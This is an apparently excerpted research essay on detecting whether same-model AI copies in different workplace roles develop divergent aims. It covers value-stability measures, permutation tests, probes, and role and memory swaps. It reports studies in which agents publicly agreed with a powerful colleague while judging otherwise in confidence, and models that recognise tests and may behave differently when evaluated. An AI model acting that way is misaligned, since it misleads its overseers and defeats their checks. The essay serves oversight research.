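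The copies should also answer separately. Erisken and colleagues found that groups of models often gave different, and sometimes more extreme, answers than their members gave alone. A group's answers may show what the team would decide, but if the buyer copy has just read the inspector copy's answer, its own answer is no longer independent.

### Two kinds of stability

In *Stick to your Role!*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) used two measures from psychology to test whether a model's stated values stay the same when the topic of conversation changes. They had each model chat briefly with another copy of itself about grammar, a joke, a poem, history or chess. They then gave the model a values questionnaire, asking each question separately after the same conversation and shuffling the answer options.

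Rank-order stability is the degree to which several individuals keep the same order on one value across contexts. Researchers rank the individuals by how much they express the value in each context, then correlate the rankings. In the firm, this would show whether the inspector always cares more than the buyer about faulty goods. Ipsative stability is the degree to which one individual's values keep the same order across contexts. Researchers rank the values within that individual in each context and correlate those rankings. This would show whether the buyer always cares more about late deliveries than about faulty goods.

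Rank-order stability tells a tester little when there are only two copies, because they either keep their order or swap it, so the correlation can only be 1 or −1. It becomes useful with several buyers and inspectors from separate runs of the team. Neither measure detects a shift that leaves the order intact. For example, if every copy came to care twice as much about delays, rank-order stability would not change.

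Kovač and colleagues told models to play 60 characters from Tolkien's books or 50 real people. The most stable model reached a rank-order correlation of only 0.43 for the characters and 0.50 for the real people. Studies of people have found higher correlations, 0.57 between the ages of 10 and 12 and 0.66 between 20 and 28, even though those people had years to change and the models had only a conversation about a topic such as chess. For the one model tested in longer conversations, the correlation fell from 0.42 after three messages to 0.15 after 43.

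The model's ipsative stability, meaning how steadily each character ranked its own values, stayed high throughout, but the rankings became more alike as all the characters drifted towards one profile. If a buyer and an inspector on a working team give similar answers after a long conversation, they may have kept their shared aims, or the questioning may have gone on long enough for both to fall back on the model's usual way of answering.

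Those models date from 2023 and early 2024, and newer results look better. *Stable Personas* (2026) reports that differences between repeated conversations under identical conditions made up only about 7% of the total variance, both in the models' descriptions of themselves and in observers' ratings. But the personas varied widely in intensity, with average self-report scores from about 1 to about 30, so almost any noise would be small by comparison. A buyer and an inspector that differ only slightly could be much harder to tell apart.

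Low rank-order stability would be good evidence against divergent aims. If the inspector copy cares more about faulty goods than the buyer copy does after a conversation about samples, but less after one about chess, its role has not given it a lasting preference. High stability would be weaker evidence for divergent aims, because a firmly worded role prompt can produce the same answers every time without giving the copy an aim that remains when the prompt is removed.

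### How far a role moves the answers

Kunkel and colleagues tested this with a German survey of environmental attitudes, whose 17 items give a score from 0 to 10 for emotional concern and another for beliefs. They gave three models each of six roles, such as the chief financial officer (CFO) of a large corporation, an NGO employee and a scientist. If a model scores (a₀, c₀) with no role and (a_r, c_r) in role r, its sensitivity to roles is the average over the six roles of

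√((a_r − a₀)² + (c_r − c₀)²).

The researchers also tried giving the role to the user, with "I am the CFO" instead of "You are the CFO". The table shows the average shift for each model.

| Model | Role given to the model | Role given to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 | 2.03 | 1.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.68 | 1.93 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.28 | 0.74 |

The NGO role raised both scores in all three models, and the role of an economically liberal politician tended to lower them. Answers in the CFO role were closer to those given without a role, though often a little less green. The NGO result isn't surprising, since the prompt mentioned a focus on "social and environmental justice", which is close to the attitude the survey measures.

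Averaged over the six roles, Claude's answers shifted more when the user had the role than when Claude did. A model talking to a CFO has no role of its own, so a large part of such shifts may come from adapting to the situation or the listener. In the invented firm, a copy may likewise give an inspector's answer only because the tester addresses it as "our inspector". Random changes in the answers also inflate the sensitivity figures somewhat, because a distance can't be negative.

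Reusens and colleagues tested whether models keep an assigned persona when the task changes. They gave five models personas based on occupation, personality, politics or happiness, and collected survey answers, essays, posts and conversations. They measured how evenly the results were spread over the possible labels, using the normalized entropy −Σ P(x) log P(x) / log |X|, where P(x) is the share of responses with label x and |X| is the number of labels. The entropy is 0 if every response gets the same label and 1 if the labels are equally common. For occupations it was 0.21 with Qwen-2.5 and 0.23 with Llama-3.3-70B, so the responses reflected the assigned occupation quite reliably. Political personas were less consistent, at 0.41 and 0.40, partly because many questions didn't call for a political view.

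Assigning an occupation also affected traits that nobody had mentioned. Qwen's personality labels varied less when it was given an occupation (0.15) than when it was given an explicit personality (0.25). Reusens and colleagues attribute such spillovers to stereotypes and the models' default traits. They also found that models had difficulty staying careless or disagreeable when told to. A copy working as an inspector could therefore sound cautious about everything, even matters the firm has given it no instructions on, because the model associates inspectors with caution.

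*Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (Eren, Brennen and colleagues, 2026) found that models associate different occupations with different values. Five models answered ten questions from an international values survey in the role of each of 234 occupations, for example as "an average human being working as an accountant". The answers stayed within a broadly Western range, but they were more secular for auditors and risk analysts and put more weight on self-expression for therapists and designers. Eren and colleagues say the results show how models organize occupational identities. Because the prompt asks for a portrayal, the results don't show what a model would choose after months of working as an auditor.

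Models can also produce a coherent set of values on request. Rozen and colleagues found that with plain instructions, the models' answers lacked the structure found in people, who tend to score high on compatible values together and low on conflicting ones. Adding one sentence that told the model to answer as a person who holds a particular value produced that structure. The buyer's answers could therefore be coherent even if it is only playing a role.

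A simple control is to ask fresh copies with no role to guess how a typical buyer would answer each item. If the working buyer's answers match the guesses, playing the role of a buyer explains them as well as having a buyer's aims does. If the working buyer is much more worried about delays than the typical buyer, and its notes are full of complaints about delays, its history is a more likely explanation. The difference between playing a buyer and having a buyer's aims matters little if the copy also acts on a typical buyer's preferences in real decisions, but it matters a great deal if the copy answers in character and then decides as the managers would.

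### Measuring disagreement between roles

Two identical copies will disagree half the time on a question with two options if each is equally likely to choose either one. To find out how much of the disagreement comes from the copies' roles, the tester has to subtract the rate at which a copy in a single role gives different answers when asked the same question twice.

Suppose an item has two options, and the buyer chooses option A with probability p₁ and the inspector with probability p₂. Two independent answers from the buyer disagree if one is A and the other is B, which has probability 2p₁(1 − p₁). For the inspector, the probability is 2p₂(1 − p₂). The average disagreement within roles is therefore

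p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) = p₁ + p₂ − p₁² − p₂².

One answer from each role will disagree with probability

p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁) = p₁ + p₂ − 2p₁p₂.

Subtracting the disagreement within roles from the disagreement between them leaves

p₁² + p₂² − 2p₁p₂ = (p₁ − p₂)².

For the doubtful batch, the buyer recommends shipping in 70% of trials and the inspector in 20%. Disagreement is 0.62 between roles and averages 0.37 within them. The difference of 0.25 is the square of the 0.5 gap between the two recommendation rates.

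Suppose the managers ask each copy 40 two-option questions, ten times per question (the figures are again invented). For each question, this gives 45 pairs of answers within each role and 100 between the roles. Averaged over the questions, the share of pairs that disagree is 0.18 within roles and 0.21 between them. The square root of the 0.03 difference is about 0.17, so the root-mean-square gap between the roles' choice probabilities is about 17 percentage points.

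The tester should not pair an answer with itself, because that would lower the disagreement within roles from 0.18 to 0.162 and raise the apparent gap to about 22 points. Five of those points would come only from the arithmetic error.

The average also doesn't show which items account for the gap. The buyer and the inspector might differ by 17 points on every item, or by about 55 points on four items and not at all on the other 36. A uniform difference might be a general difference in tone, whereas four large gaps that all involve late deliveries would look more like a difference in aims. The managers should look at the items one by one before they interpret the average.

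The same calculation applies to the control comparisons. If two buyers from separate runs show an excess of 0.02, most of the 0.03 excess may have causes other than the copies' jobs.

### Shuffling the role labels

An excess of 0.03 could be luck. A permutation test estimates how often luck alone would produce an excess at least that large. For each item, the tester pools all 20 answers and randomly labels ten "buyer" and ten "inspector", then recalculates the excess over the 40 items. The tester repeats this many times, say 9,999. If k of the repetitions give an excess of at least 0.03, the p-value is (k + 1)/10,000. A small p-value means that an excess this large would be unlikely if the labels made no difference to the answers.

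With 40 items, ten independent answers per role and this much disagreement, chance alone would usually produce an excess within about 0.015 of zero, and would be very unlikely to produce one of 0.03. If the managers saw an excess that large, they could conclude that this buyer and this inspector answer differently, but the test would not show whether the difference came from their aims, from how they portray their roles, or from a fact that one of them lacks.

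The ten answers come from one saved buyer, so the result may not hold for buyers in general. To test the roles themselves, the managers need answers from several runs of the team. When they swap the buyer and inspector labels in a run, they should swap them for all of that run's answers together. With five runs, there are 2⁵ = 32 ways to assign the labels. Swapping the labels in every run leaves the excess unchanged, so there are at most 16 different results, and the p-value can't fall below 1/16, or about 6%. Five runs therefore can't meet the usual 5% threshold, however large the difference between the roles. With six runs, the minimum is about 3%.

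A non-significant result does not prove that the copies have equal values. If the managers had used only ten items and five answers per role, chance would typically move the excess up or down by 0.02 or more, and they would often miss a true excess of 0.03. To claim that the copies are close, they must decide in advance how large a gap they can tolerate, then show that the true gap is probably smaller. If they can accept a root-mean-square gap of ten points, the upper end of the confidence interval for the excess must lie below 0.01. Even 40 items and ten answers per role would barely be enough for that.

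Collecting more answers won't help if no question covers the subject on which the copies differ. A buyer and an inspector that agree about deliveries and returns may still disagree about whether to report a costly mistake to the managers. The copies might also choose the same option because both predict which answer the managers want to hear. Kovač and colleagues found only a weak link between stated values and behaviour. Even for the most stable model, the correlation between a character's benevolence score and the number of coins it gave to a beggar was below 0.3.

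## Checking the answers against private statements, conduct and activations

When the inspector copy says it would rather deliver late than ship a faulty batch, it may be reporting a preference, saying what an inspector would say, or giving the answer it expects the managers to like. It may also have worked out that it's being tested. Its words could be the same in all these cases, so the managers need evidence beyond the questionnaire. They can ask again in confidence, watch what the copy chooses while working, and, if they can access the model's internals, examine the numbers it computes as it answers.

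### Asking again off the record

In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (2026), Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues had two copies of the same model debate a decision, and gave each copy a public channel and a confidential one. In one scenario, two scientists decide whether to submit a paper now or wait for more experiments. In the others, a committee considers a promotion and a coalition of environmental groups considers endorsing a climate bill. One copy, α, always had less power than the other, β. For example, α was the junior scientist and β the senior one.

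Each debate lasted five rounds. In each round, every copy filled in a confidential survey, made a confidential statement, filled in a public survey and made a public statement. Each statement opened with a choice, such as "submit now" or "delay submission". Only the public statements entered the shared history, so a copy never saw anyone's confidential answers, including its own. Its role, the topic and the history were the same in both channels, so any consistent difference between its confidential and public choices was due to the promise of confidentiality.

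The researchers also varied α's stakes in the debate. In two conditions, which they call alignment-inducing, α had a reason to please β, who, for example, had helped α's career or would soon lead the committee deciding on α's tenure. In two others, α had a reason to stick to its own view. For example, a rival group had once published first while α waited for more experiments. The fifth condition added nothing to the roles. Nobody told the copies to agree, persuade or protect their careers. Ten models, three scenarios, five conditions and five repeats gave 750 debates. The table shows how often a copy's public and confidential choices differed.

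| Condition | α | β |
|---|---|---|
| Roles only | 2.8% | 0.3% |
| Reason for α to keep its own view | 0.5% | 2.7% |
| Reason for α to please β | 39.9% | 0.6% |

β is a useful control because it had the same confidential channel in the same debates, and its choices hardly ever differed. Confidentiality alone therefore does not make copies change their answers. Extra background text doesn't either, since α was consistent when the background supported its own view.

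α's choices differed in about 9% of rounds with Claude Opus 4.6 and 91% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged over the two alignment-inducing conditions. α's stated reasons also changed. After the researchers removed the opening choices, a program that compares the meaning of two texts rated 19% of α's public and confidential statements as contradictory, up from 2% with roles only.

In one promotion debate, a copy of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite opposed the candidate both publicly and in confidence in the first round. From the second round on, it supported the candidate publicly but kept opposing them in confidence. In the last round, it explained that it had "publicly aligned with the committee to maintain momentum and honor my sponsor's influence".

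### A new aim or a role well played

Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues treat a copy's confidential answer as a second output, produced for a different audience. They warn against taking it as what the copy really thinks, and they claim no privileged access to the model's beliefs.

The paper's data support the warning, because social pressure also changed the confidential answers. When β was going to have power over α's future, Claude's α agreed with β publicly in 36% of rounds and confidentially in 27%, compared with about 1% in each channel when the agents had only roles. The two channels differed in only 9% of rounds, partly because agreement rose in both. Comparing the channels only with each other would miss most of this shift, so each also needs to be compared with its own baseline.

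Sometimes a copy gave in to the pressure in its confidential answer but not in its public one. In the same condition, DeepSeek V3.2's α agreed with β more often in confidence (27%) than in public (11%). One copy of Grok 4 publicly insisted on formal criteria for promotion, then confided that it supported the candidate out of gratitude to the senior leader.

α may have acquired a new aim, such as protecting its career. Only its public recommendation goes on record, and that recommendation often departed from the judgement α gave in confidence in ways that helped its standing. Nobody had instructed α to put its standing first.

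Role-play seems the simpler explanation for the difference between α's public and confidential answers. A junior colleague who flatters the boss in public and grumbles in private is a familiar character, and a model playing that character well would do both. In two of the three scenarios, α's role description stated which way it would lean if it considered only the merits, so its confidential answer may have followed the prompt. Those statements can't fully explain the differences, since the scenario about the scientific paper didn't include one and produced the largest differences. Even β, which had nobody to please, occasionally admitted doubts about the position it was defending. One β explained that "my role depends on maintaining coalition unity".

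The experiment can't settle the question because α always kept its role. If the same model stopped favouring its sponsor once it no longer had a career to protect, the aim would at most be tied to that role.

The managers of the invented firm could still use this check by asking each copy about the doubtful batch twice, once in a message that the other copy will read and once in confidence. If the gap between the buyer and the inspector shrank from 50 points to 10 (an invented figure) in confidence, most of it would have come from what each copy was willing to say in front of the other. If the gap stayed at 50, the managers could largely rule out that explanation, but the copies might still be playing their assigned roles both times.

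### Values stated and values acted on

Conduct is harder to fake than an answer, if only because a copy has to fake it consistently over many decisions. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) compared ten models' answers about their values with the choices they made. They took 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit, about subjects such as careers, money and family, and wrote possible actions that each express one of ten values. The models answered 15,000 questions by choosing one of four actions, and filled in a standard questionnaire about the same values. The correlation between the values in a model's questionnaire answers and those expressed by its choices averaged 0.32. For 47 people who did a shorter version, it was 0.41.

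Given the low figure for people, a gap between stated and enacted values can't be proof of a hidden aim, or most of the volunteers would have one. The models' choices were also almost identical, with correlations of at least 0.99 between every pair, even though different companies had trained them. This suggests that the choices depend heavily on which advice is sensible and reveal little about a model's own values. Choosing an action from a list is also different from carrying it out.

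Part of the gap may come from how researchers ask. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, had 24 models compare 16 values in pairs, then choose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas. When the models had to pick a side in both tasks, the value rankings from the two tasks often matched poorly. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, the correlation was about 0.2. When the researchers let the models answer "depends" or "equal preference" to the abstract questions and dropped those answers, this model's correlation rose to about 0.7. Many of its forced answers had apparently reflected preferences it barely had. But when the models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, many did so almost every time, and the correlations fell to around zero or below.

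A tester should therefore let the copies say they have no preference when answering questions, but make them choose in tasks. Reminding a copy of its stated values does not reliably make its choices match them. Mahajan and colleagues put each model's own ranking into its prompt before the dilemmas, and the match often got worse, including for all the Claude models.

Some evidence about models' conduct comes from questionnaires. In *Teaching Values to Machines*, Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) told models to imagine being a person who greatly values power, tradition or one of eight other things. The resulting links between values and behaviour resembled those found in people, with an average correlation of about 0.59. But the models mostly reported their behaviour by rating how likely they were to donate to a cause or how often they did everyday things. A copy that is good at playing a buyer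 could give the expected ratings even if it would act differently when making purchases.

Suppose both of the firm's copies say they would accept four late deliveries to avoid one faulty batch. The managers then ask each copy to schedule the same week's production, a job outside both their usual roles, using the same figures for the risk of faults. The inspector holds doubtful batches until avoiding one faulty batch means four late deliveries, while the buyer stops when it means one. (These figures are invented.) The copies gave the same answer, but in practice they accepted different numbers of late deliveries to avoid a faulty batch.

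That could still be a mistake by the buyer. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports that agents in simple grid worlds often represented the relevant facts and the value of each action more reliably than they acted on them. A model can therefore choose poorly because it fails to use what it has worked out. Mistakes of this kind should vary from one schedule to the next, or at least appear in the inspector's schedules too. If the buyer repeatedly errs towards speed and the inspector doesn't, a mistake becomes a less convincing explanation.

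The copy's written reasoning may help show where the failure occurs. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) proposes counting how many values carry over from a model's reasoning to its answer, how many it suppresses, and how many appear only in the answer. If a buyer's reasoning mentions faults but its schedule doesn't account for them, it has a different problem from a buyer that never considers them.

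### Conduct that belongs to the task

The task can change a copy's conduct as well as its answers. Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026), in *The Story Shapes the Agent*, measured this with three text games that share the same structure but have the player investigate a disease, a computer fault or a theft. Each game has four stages, and at every turn the player can read a document, talk to someone, run a test or move. Three models played a total of 1,890 sessions with ten personalities, such as "methodical and thorough".

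The story explained between 5 and 31 times as much of the variation in reading, talking and testing as the personality did. Models talked most in the disease game, read most in the computer game and tested most in the detective game. These habits were not useful adaptations to the games, since talking more in the disease game went with less success for two of the three models, as did testing more in the detective game.

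Personality still mattered within each game. A classifier trained on sessions of one game identified the personality behind other sessions of that game 32% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. In a different game, it was right 10.4% of the time, so the patterns it had learned were almost useless there.

A few personalities carried over better between games, mostly those whose descriptions pointed to a particular action. One "prefers learning through conversation", which in any game means talking. When Wang and colleagues removed the action-related words from one description that had carried over well, but kept its psychological content, consistency between games fell by 95%.

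These personalities are styles of learning, so the result suggests only that habits are a bad way to identify aims, which may still carry over between tasks. The managers should record which outcomes each copy gives up and which it protects, and ignore how many documents it reads. As with the questions, they should vary the task for both copies, for example from scheduling production to staffing a warehouse, but keep the choice between speed and reliability.

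Even a preference that survives the change of story may only be an instruction from the prompt, such as "choose the cheapest option".

### Reading a copy's internal state

As a language model processes text, each of its layers turns every word, or piece of a word, into a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple formula for detecting one feature from this list. If h is the list, the probe computes a score w·h + b, where the weights w and the constant b are learned from labelled examples. A high score means the feature is probably present. The calculation takes little computing power and doesn't rely on what the copy says, but it requires access to the activations, which companies that sell a model as a service don't usually provide.

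In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used a related method to map the characters that three models with publicly available weights can play. They had each model play 275 characters, from editor to ghost, with five prompts and 240 questions per character. They averaged the activations over the answers that were sufficiently in character, then did the same for the model's normal answers as an assistant. The Assistant Axis is the direction in activation space found by subtracting the average for all the characters from the average for the assistant. Projecting a new answer's activations onto this axis measures how close the model is to its normal behaviour as an assistant.

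The axis also has a causal effect on behaviour. Pushing the activations towards the assistant end made the models less likely to follow prompts to play harmful characters. Keeping the activations within their normal range cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without reducing performance on the researchers' benchmarks.

Distance from the assistant is the wrong scale for comparing a firm's buyer and inspector, because both copies could get the same score while having different aims. Evaluators, reviewers, analysts and consultants are all close to the assistant end, so an inspector probably would be too, and a buyer might not be far away. Lu and colleagues found that "angel" and "demon" are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives harmful answers more often.

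The score also changes with the conversation. The user's latest message predicted a model's position on the axis well. Coding questions kept the model at the assistant end, while requests to reflect on its own nature pushed it away. A tester who questions a copy at length about its aims may therefore change what they are trying to measure.

### Separating the role from the aim

Someone could train a new probe on the firm's own copies. It would distinguish the buyer from the inspector, but it could do so from their vocabulary, which differs even between loyal copies. In that case it would be detecting their roles rather than a difference in aims.

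Calibrating teams offer a way around this. The tester makes four kinds of copy, a loyal and a selfish buyer and a loyal and a selfish inspector, and averages the activations of each kind while the copies consider the same decision. Writing m for these averages, the direction to look for is

d = ½[m(selfish buyer) − m(loyal buyer) + m(selfish inspector) − m(loyal inspector)].

Anything that depends only on the job is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. The selfish buyer and the selfish inspector want different things, low costs and few faults, so what remains should be closer to "puts its department before the firm". The direction must then also work on a third role that wasn't used to find it, such as an accountant.

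Even then, the probe might have learned to recognize the sentence that made the copies selfish. The tester should plant the objective in many wordings and give the loyal copies equally prominent instructions. A harder problem is that a loyal buyer also has to think about purchasing costs to advise the firm, so its activations may represent its department's interests even if those interests don't affect its decisions. To check whether they do, the tester can add d to a loyal copy's activations and see whether its common decision changes. This may not work, because in the grid worlds of *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, editing the activations during a model's reasoning gave only limited control over what it did.

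Researchers who audit models for hidden objectives face a similar problem, and *AuditBench* (2026) gives them models with hidden behaviours for comparing techniques. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that needs no probe, in which the auditor trains a small part of the model on a small, fixed set of examples. This can reveal a hidden behaviour even when the auditor doesn't know what normally triggers it. The method has worked in controlled settings, but its inventors have not yet compared it with other methods.

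An audit of the weights could help the firm find a disposition that only some prompts trigger, such as favouring low prices whenever purchasing comes up. But the copies share their weights, so the audit can't show which copy has been acting on the disposition. It would also miss an aim that exists only in the buyer's notes.

### When a copy recognizes a test

All these checks depend on a copy behaving the same way under test as it does at work. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) gives reason to doubt that it does. In each of six open-weight models, activations in at least some layers distinguished tests from ordinary use, and the later stages of training made the distinction sharper. The models' answers mentioned the difference only some of the time, so searching a copy's answers for remarks such as "this looks like a test" will miss cases.

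A copy that recognizes a test has little reason to believe a promise of confidentiality. It may give its most presentable answer both openly and in private, and the managers would mistake the agreement for honesty. In a trial task, it may schedule the week's production as a devoted employee would, so its conduct matches its answers even though its daily work does not. A probe of the copies' activations is also trained on examples from staged teams. It may have partly learned to recognize tests, so its scores could mean something different when the firm applies it to copies doing real work.

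Copies with the same aims could also behave differently because one is quicker to recognize a test. An inspector works with samples and pass marks, so it may suspect sooner than a buyer that a question about a doubtful batch is a test. If it then becomes more careful, the managers would see a cautious inspector and a relaxed buyer, and might attribute the difference to their roles rather than to the inspector's suspicion.

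Probes for test recognition are not yet good enough to screen out such cases. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, with guessing giving 0.5. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) compares ten probes on four sets of prompts, and the best had a median AUC of 0.661. Another scored 0.931 on one set and below 0.5 on a different one. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) also raises the possibility that such probes react to the layout of test questions instead of to recognition of a test.

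The managers can at least find out how artificial their tests look. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) shows a model the transcript of a conversation and asks up to 20 yes-or-no questions about whether it came from a test or from real use. Some of the questions avoid the word "evaluation" and ask, for example, whether the exchange seems spontaneous. The transcript's score is the average over the K questions, (1/K) Σ v_k, where v_k is 1 if the answer to question k points to a test and 0 otherwise. The firm could mix its trial schedules with real ones, give both to fresh copies and compare the scores. If the trials score much higher, the managers should rewrite them, perhaps by taking a real week's orders and changing only the figures that matter. Equal scores would be encouraging, but a copy in the middle of a job may notice things a fresh copy can't, because it has months of notes to compare the task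 with.

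## Swapping roles and memories between copies

The simplest way to test whether a copy's job explains its behavior is to give that job to a different copy. The invented firm's managers could restart the saved buyer and inspector and swap their role prompts. The former buyer would probably start examining samples, and the former inspector would start asking suppliers for quotes.

The managers would learn almost nothing about the copies' aims by swapping the buyer and inspector roles. If both copies serve the firm, each should take up its new job as soon as it gets the prompt, because that is how a team divides its labour. But if the buyer's prompt makes any copy value low costs for their own sake, the new buyer would still ask for quotes and the new inspector would still examine samples, so each copy's behaviour would match its new role in both cases.

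The swap becomes informative when the managers also ask each copy, in both jobs, about a decision that belongs to neither, such as whether to ship the doubtful batch. A copy that ranks outcomes as the firm does should give the same advice in either job, as long as it has the same information and knows that its answer will settle the matter. If it recommends shipping more often as a buyer than as an inspector, its role has affected its advice.

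The managers also have to exchange only one part of the copies' contexts at a time and keep the rest fixed, because a copy that receives the buyer's prompt, notes, tools and conversation is simply the buyer. In a role swap, a copy gets another copy's role prompt and keeps its own memory. In a memory transplant, it gets another copy's accumulated memory and keeps its own role prompt.

### Workers who became foremen

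*The Effects of Changes in Roles on the Attitudes of Role Occupants* (Lieberman, 1956) is a well-known precedent with people. Lieberman surveyed 2,354 workers at an American appliance manufacturer in 1951. Over the following year, 23 of them became foremen and 35 became union stewards, who represent their fellow workers in dealings with the company. Lieberman surveyed both groups again at the end of 1952, along with similar workers who had not changed jobs. The new foremen had become more favourable to management and more critical of the union, and the new stewards had moved towards the union, though less strongly. Because the first survey came before the job changes, the foremen's new views could not simply be the ones that had got them promoted.

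By 1954, eight of the 23 foremen were ordinary workers again and 12 were still foremen, while 14 of the stewards had returned to the shop floor and six were still stewards. The former foremen had mostly gone back to their old attitudes, and those who remained foremen had kept the new ones. The pattern was less clear for the stewards.

The eight former foremen still remembered the job, so remembering it was apparently not enough to sustain the attitudes that came with it. An aim tied to a role would fade in the same way when the role ended, but eight people is a very small sample, and attitudes are not quite aims. Besides a new job description, promotion gives a factory worker new colleagues, better pay and a career that depends on management. Lieberman suggested that new foremen took their standards from other foremen, and that people also like their attitudes to fit their daily work. A copy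 that receives a new prompt doesn't automatically get new colleagues or a new history of actions.

Lieberman's study has no counterpart to the memory transplant. The people in it changed roles but kept their own memories, and he could not give a foreman's memories to someone who had never been a foreman.

### Large differences between roles under a shared reward

Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) exchanged roles much more thoroughly in *ExRole*. Their teams of three agents searched a collection of documents to answer questions that required several facts. The researchers grouped the agents' turns from records of 64 earlier attempts by action and outcome, and converted the groups into the roles of researcher, analyst and verifier. They then trained a model to work in these roles.

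After training, the researchers assigned the roles to the agents in three ways and combined each assignment with three speaking orders, so that every agent played every role early, in the middle and late in the speaking order. They ran each combination on 200 questions with two versions of the system, which made 3,600 attempts.

In one version, all the agents used the same weights in the same way, so they were copies in the strict sense. The Jensen–Shannon distance between two patterns of actions is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. Different agents in the same role were 0.0045 apart on average, and different roles were 0.268 apart, about 60 times as far. For example, agents in the researcher role searched on 96.6% of their turns, analysts on 85.8% and verifiers on 61.3%.

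In the other version, the role also adjusted how strongly different trained parts of the model affected its output. The ratio there was 48. The distance between roles barely changed, at 0.265, so the adjustment did not make the roles more distinct.

The ratios are less impressive than they sound. The agents in this experiment have no lasting memory of their own, and apart from their roles, little more than a number in the prompt distinguishes them. Agents 1 and 2 would hardly differ in the same role whatever the training had done, and dividing by the small distance between them produces a large ratio. Buyers with months of their own notes could differ much more from each other.

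The size of the gap between roles is more informative because the team largely shared one reward. The reward for an attempt was the sum of the points earned on each turn, for things such as finding evidence and giving the correct answer. Training strengthened or weakened the whole team's behaviour according to this total. It did treat roles somewhat differently, since each turn also got credit for the points earned from then on and the verifier earned points for well-supported decisions, but it didn't set the roles against each other. Roles can therefore produce large, consistent differences in conduct even when agents are trained towards a shared objective. If the managers see a similar difference between buyers and inspectors, and the difference follows the prompts perfectly when they swap the prompts, they still have no evidence of divergent aims.

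The team's results would also be weak evidence of whether the copies share the same aims, because a role swap can change how well the team performs for reasons unrelated to those aims. Liu and colleagues found that accuracy depended on the order in which the roles spoke, and was highest when the verifier went first, followed by the researcher and the analyst.

### Exchanging roles and memories separately

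The managers can combine the two roles and two memories to make four kinds of copy, and ask each one about the doubtful batch. The original buyer recommends shipping in 70% of trials and the original inspector in 20%. The two mixed copies show where the difference comes from. The table gives the results expected under three simple explanations (all figures are invented).

| Pattern | Buyer role, buyer memory | Buyer role, inspector memory | Inspector role, buyer memory | Inspector role, inspector memory |
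|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the role | 70% | 70% | 20% | 20% |
| Follows the memory | 70% | 20% | 70% | 20% |
| Needs both | 70% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

If the difference follows the role, any copy with the buyer's prompt favours shipping, whatever it remembers. A role-bound aim would produce this result, but so would a copy that is only playing a typical buyer, or one that thinks its prompt requires it to argue for keeping goods moving. In all these cases, the managers should be able to fix the problem by rewriting the prompt.

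If the difference follows the memory, a new prompt won't remove it. The copy may have picked up an aim from its history, such as avoiding delay after reading months of complaints about delays, or it may simply have read something relevant to the decision.

A pattern that depends on both the prompt and the memory is easy to miss. The complaints might affect only a copy whose job is to keep the factory supplied, while an inspector treats the same notes as somebody else's problem. In that case, the managers would find nothing wrong if they tested the buyer's prompt with an empty memory or gave the buyer's notes to an inspector. Only the buyer's prompt with the buyer's notes would favour shipping, so they need to test all four combinations of prompt and memory.

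A difference can also fade with time. A copy that has just moved from buying to inspecting may still favour shipping, then stop doing so as it accumulates an inspector's notes. A single round of questions can't reveal this, so the managers have to let the restarted copies keep working in a duplicate of the firm's systems and repeat the question at intervals.

Swapping notes can itself disturb a copy's behavior. An inspector given notes about months of negotiations may treat them as another copy's file, or may answer oddly because the notes don't fit its prompt. The managers can partly check for this by giving the buyer another buyer's notes from a separate run. If these change its recommendations as much as the inspector's notes do, the effect of the inspector's notes may have little to do with the inspector's experience.

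### Fifty agents with exchangeable pasts

In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) exchanged agents' prompts and memories in all four combinations. They put fifty copies of Qwen3.5-122B in a small online society with a public feed, private messages and group workspaces. Each copy had a fixed persona (a prompt describing a character) and a memory that it wrote for itself. The researchers gave the agents no jobs, tasks or goals, and let them decide whether to communicate, with whom and how.

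The researchers ran this society ten times from the same starting point, for about 700 hours in total. The runs differed only because of randomness in the model's output and the timing changes it caused. At scheduled times, the researchers saved every agent and tested the saved versions outside the running world.

In all ten worlds, the agents first contacted many others and then settled into a few lasting pairs. Twenty-three pairs formed in at least four worlds, whereas about 12 would have done so if each agent had found the same number of lasting partners at random. Ten worlds with the same personas on another model, Llama 4 Scout, showed no such excess. In the main experiment, an agent's starting prompt partly determined which agents it spent time with, and therefore what it had to remember. The same probably happens in a firm, where a buyer's notes are full of suppliers because its role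 brought it into contact with them.

To test memory swaps, the researchers used a separate world with a 51st agent whose persona was strongly authoritarian. They gave its memory to each of 20 ordinary agents, and gave it the memory of each of those agents. All the agents kept their own personas. They then did 40 tasks, which produced 105 measures of personality and behaviour. The table shows the average distance from the centre of the ordinary agents, on a scale where 1 is the unmodified authoritarian agent's most extreme result.

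| Persona | Memory | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 0.187 |
| Ordinary | Authoritarian | 0.604 |
| Authoritarian | Ordinary | 0.567 |
| Authoritarian | Authoritarian | 0.898 |

The gap between ordinary agents and the authoritarian agent is 0.898 − 0.187 = 0.711. An authoritarian memory alone moved an ordinary agent by 0.604 − 0.187 = 0.417, or 59% of the gap. An agent with an authoritarian persona and an ordinary memory differed from the ordinary agents by 0.380, or 53% of the gap. Alisch and colleagues describe both as about 60%. Memory had the larger effect in 15 of the 20 pairs, and the average difference of 0.037 was small but statistically significant (p = 0.02).

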